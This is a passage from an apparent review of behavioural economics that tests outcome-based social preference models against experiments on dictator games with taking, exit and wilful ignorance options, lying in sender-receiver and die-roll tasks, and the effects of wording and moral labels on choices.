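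Falk and Fischbacher (2006) combined intentions with inequity aversion. In their model, player *j* is kind to player *i* if *i* ends up with more than *j*, and unkind if *i* ends up with less. This kindness or unkindness counts fully when *j* could have changed the division, and less when *j* could not. The model can explain why responders reject 8-2 even when the proposer had no choice, and why more of them do so when the proposer could have split the money evenly. It can also account for gifts in the dictator game. However, the calculation is complicated, since at every move a player has to work out how unequal the result is likely to be and what the other player could have done about it.

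Charness and Rabin added reciprocity to their utility function, which combines a player's own payoff with the lowest payoff and the total. Each player has a demerit between 0 and 1, which rises the further their behaviour falls short of an agreed standard of selflessness. In the total, the payoff of a person with demerit *r* has a weight of 1 − *kr* (or zero, if that is negative) minus *fr*. For example, with *k* = *f* = 1, a person with a demerit of one half has a weight of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so others ignore their payoff. A person with a demerit of 1 has a weight of 0 − 1 = −1, so others will give up some of their own payoff to reduce that person's. A third parameter reduces the concern for an undeserving person with a low payoff.

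Fehr and Schmidt consider the version of Charness and Rabin's model with demerits almost impossible to apply even to the simplest experiments. It defines preferences only in equilibrium and requires all players to have the same utility function. Charness and Rabin themselves used the simpler version without demerits for most of their analysis.

### Whether inequity aversion already covers intentions

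Fehr and Schmidt had an answer to these models in 1999. Their formula does not explain why α and β are positive, so the parameters may summarise reactions to intentions as well as to inequality. They argued that people usually infer bad intentions from unequal results, so somebody who wants to punish bad intentions will behave as if they disliked being behind. They knew of Blount's results and accepted that α would be lower when a random device made the offer. But people made the decisions in all the games they analysed, and Fehr and Schmidt thought the parameters should stay the same across those games.

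The mini-ultimatum games undermine this defence. Proposers chose deliberately in three of the four versions, yet the rejection rate in those three ranged from 45% to 9%. An α that summarises intentions is stable only as long as the proposer's options are. In an ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer can offer any share, so a low offer always means passing up a fair one. Using α to summarise intentions is reasonable there, but the resulting value will overstate how many people reject the same offer when the proposer had no better offer available.

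Their argument about tractability is stronger. Models with beliefs about beliefs have many equilibria even in simple games, and some are absurd, such as Rabin's equilibria in which responders get more than half the money. The theory gives no way to separate the plausible equilibria from the rest. A prediction that people will be either friendly or hostile, depending on what they expect, is of little use to a researcher who wants to know how they will respond to a contract or a voting rule.

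Models based only on intentions also fail to explain some punishment that inequity aversion can. An observer who pays to punish an ungenerous dictator has not been treated unkindly, so neither Rabin's model nor Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's explains the punishment. By 2006 Fehr and Schmidt accepted that revenge was an important motive missing from their own model, and they recommended modelling intentions explicitly where intentions are central to the problem, despite the added complexity.

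## Dictators who can take, leave or stay ignorant

Responders judge an offer partly by what else the proposer could have done, but dictators have no proposer to judge and nobody's choice to predict. If dictators' preferences depend only on payoffs, an extra option should change the behaviour only of those who choose it. Experimenters have tested this by letting dictators take money from the recipient, leave the game, or avoid learning how their choice affects the recipient.

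### Taking a dollar

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) paired students at the University of Maryland and gave each student $5 and the dictator in each pair another $5. One group of dictators could pass on up to $5, in steps of 50 cents. Another group could do the same or take $1 from the recipient. In both groups, a dictator who did nothing kept $10 and left the recipient with $5.

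| Choice | Only giving allowed (24 people) | Giving or taking $1 (46 people) | Fehr–Schmidt prediction for the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave money | 71% | 35% | 40% |
| Did neither | 29% | 43% | 0% |
| Took $1 | not possible | 22% | 60% |

The 22% follows from List's averages, which imply about ten takers, and Capraro and colleagues also put the share at about a fifth. The last column uses the 1999 parameter values. As in the ordinary dictator game, people with β above 1/2 give until both players have the same amount, which here means giving $2.50. The others keep as much as they can, so they take the dollar. The model predicts that nobody chooses anything between these two options, but the largest group did.

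The experiment also tests outcome-based preferences in general. Suppose a dictator gives $2 when only giving is allowed. The second condition keeps all the same options and adds taking a dollar, so unless the dictator is indifferent between options, they will either give $2 again or take the dollar. If the two groups had similar preferences, the share of givers therefore cannot fall by more than the share of takers. It fell by 36 percentage points, but only 22% of dictators took the dollar.

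The excess of 14 points equals the rise in the share of people who did neither. With groups this small, a rise at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The result is evidence against the whole class, but weaker evidence than Capraro and colleagues suggest when they call it clearly inconsistent with outcome-based preferences. Cox, List and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, consider List's data compatible with a fixed ranking of outcomes, apart from two people who gave $1.50. That would require at least 36% of the second group to have taken the dollar, which does not fit List's averages.

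The case against the standard models is much stronger, because they also assume that preferences are convex. Roughly, if a person likes two divisions of the money equally well, they like anything in between at least as much. Someone who gives when only giving is allowed, but takes the dollar when taking is possible, prefers both giving and taking to doing nothing. Convexity rules this out, because doing nothing lies between the two. Everyone who took or did nothing when taking was possible should therefore have given nothing when only giving was allowed. But 65% took or did nothing in the first case and only 29% gave nothing in the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Inequity aversion, Andreoni and Miller's curved utility and Charness and Rabin's formula all fail this test.

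### Taking more, and taking earned money

A third group of 50 dictators could give or take up to $5. Only 10% gave anything, and the average dictator took $2.48. This larger change is a weaker test of outcome-based preferences in general, because they are consistent with a 61-point fall in the share of givers if at least 61% of people take, and at least half did.

List notes that nearly twice as many people took $5 in this condition as took $1 in the earlier one. A person might feel bad enough about taking anything to pass up $1 but not $5. This feeling comes from the act of taking, so a utility function that depends only on payoffs cannot include it. The feeling also cannot explain why so many people stopped giving, since giving nothing was not taking in either condition. List suggests that giving nothing is uncomfortable when it is the most selfish choice available, and much less so when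 the dictator could have taken money.

A fourth group had the same options as the third, but everyone first spent 30 minutes sorting mail for a charity. The experimenters told them that the dictators had earned $10 and the recipients $5. Of the 47 dictators, 66% neither gave nor took, 28% took and 6% gave. At least half the dictators in the third group took money when facing identical payoffs, so this comparison shows that invariance fails without relying on the bound.

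### Replications

Nicholas Bardsley ran a similar experiment before List did and published it in 2008 as *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two, and giving again fell when taking was possible. Cox and colleagues conclude that his data also refute convexity but mostly fit a fixed ranking.

*Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) repeated List's comparison online with Danish adults aged 21 to 84. The dictator provisionally had 200 kroner and the recipient 100, together worth about $50. In one version dictators could only give, up to 100 kroner, and in the other they could give or take up to 100. The share who gave fell from 74% in the first version to 34% in the second. The drop was about the same size regardless of sex, age or education.

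Cappelen and colleagues tested whether dictators give less when they can take because it is unclear who owns the money. If the money is simply handed out, a dictator who may take all of it might conclude that it is all theirs. The researchers therefore had some participants first earn the money by counting coloured cells in a grid, with the same pay for everyone, so that nobody could think the other's share belonged to them. Giving still fell from 71% to 36% when taking was allowed, so uncertainty about ownership does not explain the effect.

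Zhang and Ortmann's *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (2014) pools the experiments and finds that a taking option significantly reduces giving, whereas Engel's earlier meta-analysis had found no significant effect.

### Paying to leave

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) had dictators divide $10 and then offered them $9 to leave. If a dictator left, the recipient got nothing and never learned about the game. About a third of the dictators took the $9.

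No standard social preference explains why a dictator would choose to leave. Leaving gives the dictator $9 and the recipient nothing, while a dictator who stays and gives nothing gets $10. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, leaving is worth 9 − 9β and staying to keep all $10 is worth 10 − 10β, so leaving is worse for every β below 1. An altruist should prefer to stay and give $1, because the dictator still gets $9 and the recipient gets a dollar more. Even a spiteful person should prefer to stay and keep the $10.

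Leaving makes sense for a dictator who feels obliged to give when asked, because one who would give $3 keeps only $7 by staying. Dana and colleagues tested whether the obligation depends on what the recipient knows. In a private version of the game, recipients never learned about the game, and any gift reached them as part of their pay for another task. Almost no dictators paid to leave. Dictators had the same options and payoffs in both versions, so the recipients' knowledge must have made the difference.

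In *Is generosity involuntary?*, Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007) asked dictators for the smallest payment they would accept to leave the game, which averaged 82% of the money at stake. The same dictators also decided how much to give, so the result does not rely on two groups being alike.

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) studied an exit that cost nothing. In their first experiment, run in Berkeley and Barcelona, one group divided 10 dollars or euros as usual. Another group could either do the same or receive 10, with nothing for the other person. The exit adds no new outcome, because a dictator who enters can also keep all 10. It should therefore attract only people who would have given nothing, leaving the share of people who give unchanged, but that share fell from 61% to 23%.

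In a second experiment, people made several such decisions as the sum in the game rose from 10 to as much as 20 and the exit still paid 10. At 11, a dictator who entered could keep 10.50 and give away 50 cents, leaving both people better off than if the dictator had taken the exit. Many people left anyway. This suggests they would have shared if they had entered, but preferred not to have to decide.

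The option to leave also changes who plays. When Lazear and colleagues made entering more profitable, more people entered, but the additional entrants were mainly the least generous of those who share. When entering was costly, fewer people entered, and they shared generously. Average giving in an experiment where everyone has to play is therefore a poor guide to giving where people can stay away, as they usually can outside the laboratory.

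One simple explanation for the exit results is that leaving seems more acceptable than keeping everything. Capraro and Perc report that Krupka and Weber's raters judged leaving much less inappropriate.

### Not wanting to know

A dictator can also avoid choosing between money and generosity by not finding out whether they conflict. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, first gave dictators a plain choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other person, and $5 each. About 74% chose $5 each.

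Other dictators saw only their own payoffs, $6 for option A and $5 for option B. The other person's payoffs were equally likely to be either of these:

| | Other person gets if A | Other person gets if B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $1 | $5 |
| Interests agree | $5 | $1 |

Dictators could click a button to find out which case applied, at no cost, but about 44% did not. When interests conflicted, about 38% of dictators chose the equal division, half the share that did so in the plain version.

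Looking never hurts a person with outcome-based preferences, and it helps anyone who would choose differently in the two cases. For a Fehr–Schmidt player with β = 0.6, A is worth 3 when interests conflict and 5.4 when they agree, so choosing A without looking is worth 4.2 on average. Looking, then choosing B only when interests conflict, is worth 5.2 on average. In the model, looking is better for anyone with β above 0.2.

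People who would take the $6 in either case lose nothing by not looking. They made up about 26% of dictators in the plain version, so at most about that share should have stayed ignorant. The groups were again small, but the effect has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis covering more than 6,000 participants, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it. The difference should be zero if people cared only about payoffs.

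Some of this ignorance may be inertia, because dictators who do nothing stay uninformed. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) varied the default. The share who stayed ignorant was 45% when people had to click to become informed, 25% when they had to click either way, and only 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. The 25% is the fairest estimate of how many people deliberately avoid the information. It is about the share who would take the $6 knowingly, so a single experiment with an active choice could look consistent with preferences over payoffs alone.

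### Protecting one's own opinion of oneself

*Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models why people might avoid learning how their choices affect others. It treats a person as having two selves, a decision-maker and an observer. The decision-maker knows how altruistic the person is, while the observer infers this from what the person does, much as people sometimes judge their own character by their behaviour. The decision-maker cares about money, the other person's welfare, and the observer's opinion.

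Someone who looks and then takes the $6 at the other person's expense gives the observer clear evidence of selfishness, while someone who looks and gives up a dollar earns a good opinion. Not looking is a compromise for weakly altruistic people, because the observer can still believe that they would have been generous if they had known. People who care a lot about others look, because they want to act on what they learn.

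In the theory, an observer holds the decision to stay ignorant against a person, but much less than acting selfishly with full knowledge. If the most altruistic people always look, an observer who sees somebody not look can infer that this person isn't one of them. The field's main review, by Fehr and Charness, wrongly said that the observer infers nothing negative from this decision. Fehr corrected the error in December 2025 in *Corrigendum to "Social Preferences"*.

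In Vu and colleagues' meta-analysis, people who chose to become informed acted altruistically about 7 percentage points more often than people who received the information automatically. The self-image model predicts this because the people who choose to look are more generous on average, but so does any theory in which selfish people do not bother to look. The finding is therefore weak evidence for self-image in particular.

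Self-image explains the exit experiments less well. A dictator who keeps $10 in the private game learns as much about their own character as one who keeps it in the ordinary game, but almost nobody paid to leave the private game. The dictators who paid to leave the ordinary game seem to have cared about what the recipient would expect or think, which is closer to the wish to appear fair that Andreoni and Bernheim describe.

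### Giving as an artefact of the experiment

Bardsley thought his results favoured the explanation that dictators give because the experiment's design suggests they should. Psychologists call such cues experimenter demand. In the usual dictator game, an experimenter hands someone money and asks how much they want to pass on. Giving is the only action on offer, so participants may reasonably conclude that the experimenter expects some of it. When taking is also possible, the experimenter no longer seems to be asking for a gift.

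This explanation accounts for the taking results at least as well as any social preference does. It also has some independent support, since Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) found much less giving when not even the experimenter could link a choice to a person. List suspected that, with full anonymity and suitable wording, nearly all dictators who could take $5 would take all of it.

Anonymity alone does not remove the effect, though. In the Danish experiment, Statistics Denmark recruited the participants and held the key to their login codes, so the researchers did not know who made which choice. Even so, 74% of dictators gave when only giving was possible. This result does not refute the demand explanation, because even anonymous participants could have inferred from the list of options what the researchers wanted.

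The private game in the exit experiment is harder to explain by experimenter demand. The same experimenters offered dictators $9 to leave in both versions, so the experimenters' wishes should have been equally clear in each. But dictators left only when the recipient would otherwise have learned about the game.

If Bardsley is right, the gifts that theorists used to argue for concern about others, and in part to estimate its strength, would be evidence of obedience to the experimenter instead. People could still have fixed, mostly selfish preferences over payoffs, with experimenter demand also affecting their choices in some designs. The criticism applies less to rejections in the ultimatum game, because an experimenter who offers a choice between accepting and rejecting does not obviously favour either.

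### Moral reference points

Cox, List and their co-authors propose a theory that falls between explaining dictators' choices by fixed preferences and dismissing them as a pure artefact of the experiment. In their theory, people choose consistently, but only across sets of options that share the same moral reference point, a pair of payoffs that depends on what each player starts with and what each could be left with.

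The recipient's reference payoff is what they get if the dictator takes as much as possible. The dictator's is halfway between the dictator's starting money and what the dictator has left if the recipient receives as much as possible. The theory's main assumption, moral monotonicity, is that if one player's reference payoff rises and the other's does not, the first player never receives less. Cox, List and colleagues (2024), in a later version of *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, explain the idea with a dictator who keeps $6 of $10. Leaving the other person $4 looks generous if they could have received nothing, and selfish if $4 was the least the rules allowed.

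In List's experiment, the dictator's reference payoff is always $7.50, while the recipient's falls as the amount the dictator can take rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictator leaves the recipient their reference payoff plus 40% of what remains of the $15 after subtracting both reference payoffs.

| Options | Reference point (dictator, recipient) | Illustrated choice | Average in List's experiment |
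|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 7.50, 5 | gives $1.00 | gave $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 7.50, 4 | gives $0.40 | gave $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 7.50, 0 | takes $2.00 | took $2.48 |

A single rule reproduces the pattern of the averages, including the switch from giving to taking. But the 40% figure was chosen to fit those averages, and no individual's choices are this smooth.

Cox and colleagues also tested the theory on new data. In one experiment, students started with 19 and a recipient with 11. Some students could give or take up to 8, and others could only take. If people have a fixed ranking of outcomes, someone who takes 3 when giving is also allowed will take 3 when it isn't. The theory predicts that they will take at least 3, because the dictator's reference payoff rises from 15 to 19. A second experiment used stickers and 329 children aged three to seven. Each child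 faced every set of options, so the same child's choices could be compared. Cox and colleagues report that choices in both experiments moved with the reference points and contradicted the fixed ranking.

They found a similar pattern in games where the recipient can reply. In the investment game, a first mover with $10 can send money to a second mover, and the experimenters triple the amount sent. The moonlighting game also lets the first mover take up to $5. First movers who did not take in the moonlighting game sent $4.00 on average, against $5.97 for first movers in the investment game. The investment game average includes people who would have taken if they could and who presumably sent little, so the option to take may have a larger effect than this gap shows. Second movers returned similar amounts in both games, which makes it less likely that expectations about returns explain the difference.

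List's earned-money condition is hard for the theory to explain. Dictators took much less than in the condition where they could take up to $5, although the options and starting payoffs were the same. Cox and colleagues let the weight on the dictator's starting money rise if the dictator earned it and fall if the recipient did, but in this condition both had earned their share. A higher weight raises the dictator's reference payoff and predicts at least as much taking. To explain the lower taking, the weight would have to fall, even though the money was now more clearly the dictator's own.

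The theory extends to exits, since staying out of the game avoids the moral cost of deciding how much to share. It is less clear how it would explain wilful ignorance, where the starting money and the possible payoffs are the same whether or not the dictator looks. It also doesn't support outcome-based preferences, because under the theory the same split, $10 for the dictator and $5 for the recipient, counts as the most selfish choice in one condition and a considerate one in another.

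## Lying and the wording of choices

In List's dictator games, people who could take money had more divisions to choose from than those who could only give. A stricter test of invariance keeps the divisions the same and changes only how people get one, or the words that describe it. If utility depends only on payoffs, people should not care whether they get an extra dollar by ticking a box or by telling a lie, or whether the instructions call one of the boxes "fair".

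### Lying for a larger share

*Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) introduced the sender-receiver game to measure how much people dislike lying. Only the sender knows what two options, A and B, pay each player. The sender tells the receiver either that A will earn the receiver more money or that B will, and the receiver then picks an option. Option A always paid the receiver more, so recommending B was a lie. Receivers followed the recommendation about 80% of the time, and senders expected them to.

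Other participants chose between the same options as dictators, without sending a message. To match the receivers' behaviour, Gneezy carried out a dictator's choice with 80% probability. The table gives the results as reported in Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), a paper also called *Deception*. Payoffs are in dollars, with the sender's or dictator's first.

| Option A | Option B | Senders who lied to get B | Dictators who chose B |
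|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 36% | 66% |
| 5, 15 | 6, 5 | 17% | 42% |
| 5, 15 | 15, 5 | 52% | 91% |

If only payoffs mattered, the last two columns would be the same. Senders lied to get a division far less often than dictators chose it, and Gneezy concluded that people care about others and also dislike lying.

The gap might also come from what senders believed. A sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what the message recommends can get option B by telling the truth, and Sutter (2009) found that many truthful senders in a repetition of the experiment were doing this. But if a fifth of Gneezy's senders had expected it, and senders had wanted B as often as dictators did, about 60%, 45% and 75% of the messages would have been lies. The actual shares were more than 20 percentage points lower in every case, so beliefs explain only part of the gap.

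The dictators' choices do not fit the standard models well. Under Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions on α and β, every dictator should choose B in all three cases, because A gives the dictator less than B does and less than the receiver gets. In the linear utility, a dictator needs a weight *w* of at least 1 to give up $1 to raise the receiver's payoff by $1, or $10 to raise it by $10. But 34% of dictators gave up the $1, and only 9% gave up the $10.

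People lied less when the same gain did more harm (17% against 36%). Hurkens and Kartik (2009) argued that the data also fit a population in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the result, so the difference need not mean that lying itself feels worse when it does more harm. Dividing the share of senders who lied by the share of dictators who chose B gives 55%, 40% and 57%, so roughly half of those who wanted B seem to have been willing to lie for it.

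Battigalli and colleagues explain the pattern by guilt: senders lose utility when they believe the receiver will get less than the receiver expected. A lie that earns the sender $1 and costs the receiver $10 causes a lot of guilt for little gain. A lie that moves $10 from receiver to sender causes less guilt per dollar than one that moves $1, because a receiver who expected less than $15 is disappointed by only part of the loss. The theory predicts the order of the three lying rates, but does not on its own explain why dictators chose B so much more often. To explain that, Battigalli and colleagues suggest that some people dislike lying as such, and that receivers therefore expect more from a sender than from a dictator.

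### Lies that benefit both players

In Gneezy's game a lie always costs the receiver money, so honesty and altruism favour the same choice. Erat and Gneezy (2012) separated these motives in *White Lies*. They told each sender that a die had come up 2, and the sender then told the receiver a number from 1 to 6. The receiver, who did not know the payoffs, picked a number. Each player got $20 if the receiver picked 2 and $30 otherwise.

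Some lies, if the receiver believes them, raise both players' payoffs and create no inequality. Selfishness, altruism, payoff-sum maximisation, maximin and inequity aversion all favour telling such a lie. In the linear utility, even a spiteful sender should lie unless *w* is below −1. Capraro and Perc consider this case particularly important because every social preference model predicts that everybody lies. But 35% of senders told the truth, and Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people think lying is wrong in itself.

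This conclusion assumes that the senders expected receivers to believe them. If the receiver follows the message with probability *f*, and otherwise picks one of the other five numbers at random, a truthful message earns the players $30 each with probability 1 − *f*. A lie does so with probability *f* + 0.8(1 − *f*). Lying therefore earns more on average if *f* is above 1/6, and a sender who thinks *f* is lower than that should tell the truth just to earn more.

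Vanberg (2017), in *Who never tells a lie?*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with euros and asked senders afterwards what they had expected. Of 106 senders, 32 told the truth, about the same share as before. But 24 of the 32 expected the receiver to pick a different number, and 19 of those 24 said they had chosen their message to get the highest payoff. Vanberg estimates that between 6% and 16% of the senders behaved as if they disliked lying for its own sake. Senders had no financial incentive to answer the questionnaire truthfully, and expecting the receiver to pick a different number is not the same as putting *f* below 1/6. Even if some of the 19 miscalculated, they weren't telling the truth out of principle.

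Vanberg ran an experiment in which senders had good reason to expect the receiver to follow their message. The 36 participants played eight rounds in fixed pairs, and both members of a pair knew that they would always earn the same amount. Only the sender knew whether a right or a wrong guess by the receiver would pay €12 each instead of €6. Senders lied in all 72 cases where a wrong guess paid more, and in 67 of these they expected the receiver to follow the message. In an earlier version, receivers could announce in advance whether they would follow, and senders lied every time the receiver had promised to follow and a wrong guess paid more.

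There were only 18 independent pairs, and the instructions called each pair a team. Senders may not have seen a false number as much of a deception, since the receiver would soon be glad of it. Vanberg suggests that people can be committed to a rule against lying and still make exceptions where the rule obviously serves no purpose. The results show that this group did not follow a strict rule against lying, but not that people don't mind lying when someone loses by it.

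The other way to deal with beliefs is to give the receiver no decision to make. In *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?*, Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues (2015) assigned each participant on Mechanical Turk to group 1 or group 2 and asked them to report their group. Telling the truth earned the participant and another person 10 cents each, while naming the wrong group earned them 15 cents each. Of the 598 participants, 83% lied.

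The other 17% cannot have been guessing what the receiver would do, and no standard social preference explains their choice. Some may have been careless, although everybody had passed comprehension questions. The participants then played a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma, and those who had told the truth gave more or cooperated more. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues suggest that some people follow moral rules whatever the consequences, and so tell the truth, cooperate and share. The correlations are weak (p = 0.035 for giving and 0.04 for cooperation), but random clicking would not obviously produce them.

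In a second condition with 614 participants, a lie cost the liar 1 cent and gave the other person 20 cents more, and only 23% lied. This is weaker evidence that people dislike lying, because telling the truth also earned them more and kept the payoffs equal at 10 cents each. An inequity-averse person should tell the truth here, since a lie leaves them 21 cents behind. Under the linear utility, anyone with *w* above 0.05 should lie. The truth-tellers in this condition gave and cooperated less than the liars, the reverse of the pattern when lying paid both people, so many of them probably just wanted to keep the extra cent.

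Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2020), in *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, reviewed 13 studies of lies that benefit both people. They count ten as showing that a significant share of people avoid such lies and three, including Vanberg's and Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues', as not showing this. In Lightle's (2013) game between an analyst and an investor, 37 of 70 participants lied on all eight occasions, and nobody told the truth more than four times. Nine of the 13 studies also included a lie that benefited only the liar. In five of these, people were more willing to tell the lie that benefited both, and in the other four there was no such difference.

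Cartwright, Xue and Brown asked participants in Britain and China to report the results of coin tosses. Many inflated their reports slightly but did not tell the lie that would have paid most. Participants were no more willing to lie when another person would also gain. A false report in this experiment deceives the experimenter, whereas a false message in the sender-receiver game deceives another participant, which may be one reason the studies' results differ.

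### Private die rolls

In the best-known task of this sort, by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), a person rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number they report. The experimenter cannot tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports would be spread evenly over the six numbers. Presumably only honest people report the number that pays least, and they roll it one time in six. Six times the share of people who report it therefore estimates the share who are honest, which was 39% in this experiment. Many of the others claimed more than they had rolled, but less than the maximum.

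*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if a die paid its number in dollars, honest people would average $3.50 and people who always reported a six would get $6. At this rate, the average payout would be about $4.10.

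Somebody who cares only about payoffs would make the same report whatever they rolled, because the possible reports and what they pay are the same after every roll. A selfish person would report the highest number. Somebody who valued the experimenter's money above their own would report the lowest, even after rolling the highest. Outcome-based preferences could produce a nearly even spread of reports only if nearly equal numbers of people happened to prefer each amount, which is hardly credible.

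After further experiments designed to distinguish between the explanations, Abeler and colleagues concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive helps to explain why some liars claim less than the maximum, since the highest number is the most suspicious. Vanberg thinks participants may believe a false report would harm the experimenter, which would explain why they are more honest about private die rolls than about a message that helps its reader. A person with this motive still cares about how the money was obtained, not just who has it.

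### The name of the game

Wording can change behaviour even when nobody has to lie. In experiments that Liberman, Samuels and Ross described most fully in 2004, about two thirds of students cooperated in the first round when the game was called the "community game", and about a third did when it was called the "Wall Street game". The payoffs and the rest of the instructions were the same. The students' reputations for being cooperative or competitive, as judged by people who lived with them, did not help predict what they did. The players expected further rounds, though, so some may have cooperated at first to encourage the other player to cooperate later, which is not possible in a one-shot game.

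Capraro and colleagues list several similar effects. Contributions to a public good depend on whether the instructions describe contributing as a benefit to others or keeping the money as a harm to them. In a trust game, behaviour depends on whether the instructions call the other player a "partner" or an "opponent". In the prisoner's dilemma, calling the options "I cooperate" and "I cheat" instead of A and B changes how many people cooperate.

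All these effects could come from beliefs alone. The name "community" may lead a conditional cooperator to expect more cooperation from others without changing their own preferences.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation in *Social framing effects* by calling a one-shot prisoner's dilemma either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. Participants again cooperated more in the Community Game. The researchers then ran a version in which only one of the two players controlled their own action. If the name made people want to cooperate, it should still have had an effect, but the difference disappeared. It also disappeared when the players moved one after the other. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that names affect people's beliefs and not their preferences.

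In the one-player version, the other player has no choice and so cannot be kind. If the name had only made people keener to return kindness, its effect would disappear there even though preferences had changed. The sequential version tests for this, because a second mover can see that the first mover has cooperated and can return the favour. A name that strengthened reciprocity should have made a difference in that game, and the experiment found none. It could have missed a small effect on preferences, but the result still makes the community game a poor argument against outcome-based preferences.

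### Giving, taking and other descriptions of the dictator game

Beliefs about another player's move cannot explain an effect of wording on dictators, because only the dictator moves. The most common test compares giving with taking. Krupka and Weber (2013) had some dictators start with $10 and decide how much to give. Others started with $5, as did the recipient, and could give money or take it. Both groups could choose any division of the $10, so the option to take did not enlarge the choice set, unlike in List's experiment. According to Capraro and Perc, dictators left the recipient more when that meant not taking money than when it meant giving it.

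Swope and colleagues (2008) had found a similar effect, but Capraro and colleagues cite four experiments that did not, by Eckel and Grossman (1996), Dreber and colleagues (2013), Halvorsen (2015) and Hauge and colleagues (2016). Dreber and colleagues tested whether social labels still have an effect when only one person decides, and found that dictators did not respond to them.

Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) found that describing a choice as giving or as taking changed both cooperation and expectations in the prisoner's dilemma but made no difference in the dictator game. Ellingsen and colleagues' explanation predicts this result. Wording may affect dictators in some settings, but the effect seems to be small or to depend on details that nobody has identified.

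Morally loaded words appear to affect choices more than a change between giving and taking does. Capraro and Vanzo (2019) described the dictator's options in six ways, some with words that imply praise or blame, and the amount of giving changed with the description. In another experiment, Capraro and co-authors asked participants "what do you personally think is the right thing to do?" before a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma. The question made them more generous, and those who played the dictator game first also cooperated more in a later prisoner's dilemma. The question also raised online donations to humanitarian charities by 44%.

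### The trade-off game

In the trade-off game, one of three people chooses between two ways to divide money among them. One division gives everyone the same amount, and the other has a larger total. In Capraro and Rand's 2018 version, the equal division paid 13 cents each, while the other paid the decider 15 cents, the second person 23 and the third 13. The experimenters labelled one division the nice choice and the other the not-nice choice, and varied which was which. Under each wording, most participants chose the division labelled nice.

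Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, pointed out two problems with interpreting this as a moral preference. The option with the larger total also paid the decider 2 cents more, so selfish people would choose it too. The instructions also described the money as already divided in one of the two ways, so the favoured option always required the decider to change something. In their version, the decider got 13 cents either way and the money had no starting division. They labelled only one option and called the other "Option 2". They preregistered the plan and analysed the choices of 784 people.

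| Option that the wording favoured | Label used | Chose 13, 23, 13 | Chose 13, 13, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger total | "be generous" for the larger total, or "be ungenerous" for the equal division | 69% | 31% |
| Equal division | "be fair" for the equal division, or "be unfair" for the larger total | 40% | 60% |

A label changed the choices of about 29% of people, whether it praised the favoured option or condemned the alternative. Those who chose the favoured option had also given more in an earlier dictator game, which Tappin and Capraro take as evidence that a preference for doing the right thing drives giving. But Bardsley's explanation of giving predicts the same correlation, because people who do what the experimenter seems to want will both give money and pick the option the experimenter calls generous.

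The new payoffs also weaken the results as evidence against outcome-based preferences. A selfish decider now gets 13 cents whatever they choose and is indifferent, so invariance makes no prediction for them. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the larger total is worth 13 − 5α cents to the decider and the equal division is worth 13. Their 1999 values for α imply that 70% of people should choose the equal division whatever the experimenters call it, while the other 30% are indifferent and might follow the label. Those 30% could produce a 29-point change, but the model could not explain why 69% chose the larger total.

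Selfish people are not indifferent in Capraro and Rand's version, because the option with the larger total paid them 2 cents more. The choices people made in it are therefore better evidence against invariance. A preference over payoffs also does not depend on whether the decider has to change a starting division, so that problem affects only the moral interpretation. Together, the two experiments make a good case that labels change one-person decisions and that payoffs alone cannot explain this.

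Capraro, Jordan and Tappin (2020), in *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?*, found the same effect in a much larger sample, with 3,610 participants across two preregistered experiments. People were more likely to choose the equal division when it was called "fair" than when the two options were called only "Option 1" and "Option 2".

They also tested whether people follow labels to look good. After the trade-off game, each participant played a trust game in which a new partner decided how much money to entrust to them. Some participants knew the partner would first learn their choice in the trade-off game, and others knew the partner would not. The label's effect was 74% as large when the partner would not find out, and the difference was not statistically significant. People therefore do not seem to follow labels mainly to impress a partner. However, the experimenters,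 who had written the label, could still see every choice, so participants may have followed it to please them.

Nearly all this evidence comes from people on Mechanical Turk deciding over a few cents. In the larger of the two experiments, they chose between 5 cents for each of three people and a division of 5, 10 and 5 cents. Capraro, Jordan and Tappin cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2019) suggesting that the labels affect choices only when the payoffs are not too large, so wording may well not decide a choice over $100.

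### Labels and moral preferences in the ultimatum game

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017) changed only the name of the responder's option to turn down an offer. Responders chose it less often when the instructions called it "reducing the proposer's payoff" than when they called it "rejecting the proposer's offer", although it left both players with nothing in either case. Responders had already seen the offer, so they did not have to predict anything. People also judged reducing the payoff to be morally worse, and Capraro and colleagues report that this judgement drove the effect. To fit this result, Fehr and Schmidt's model would need a responder's α to be lower under the "reducing" wording.

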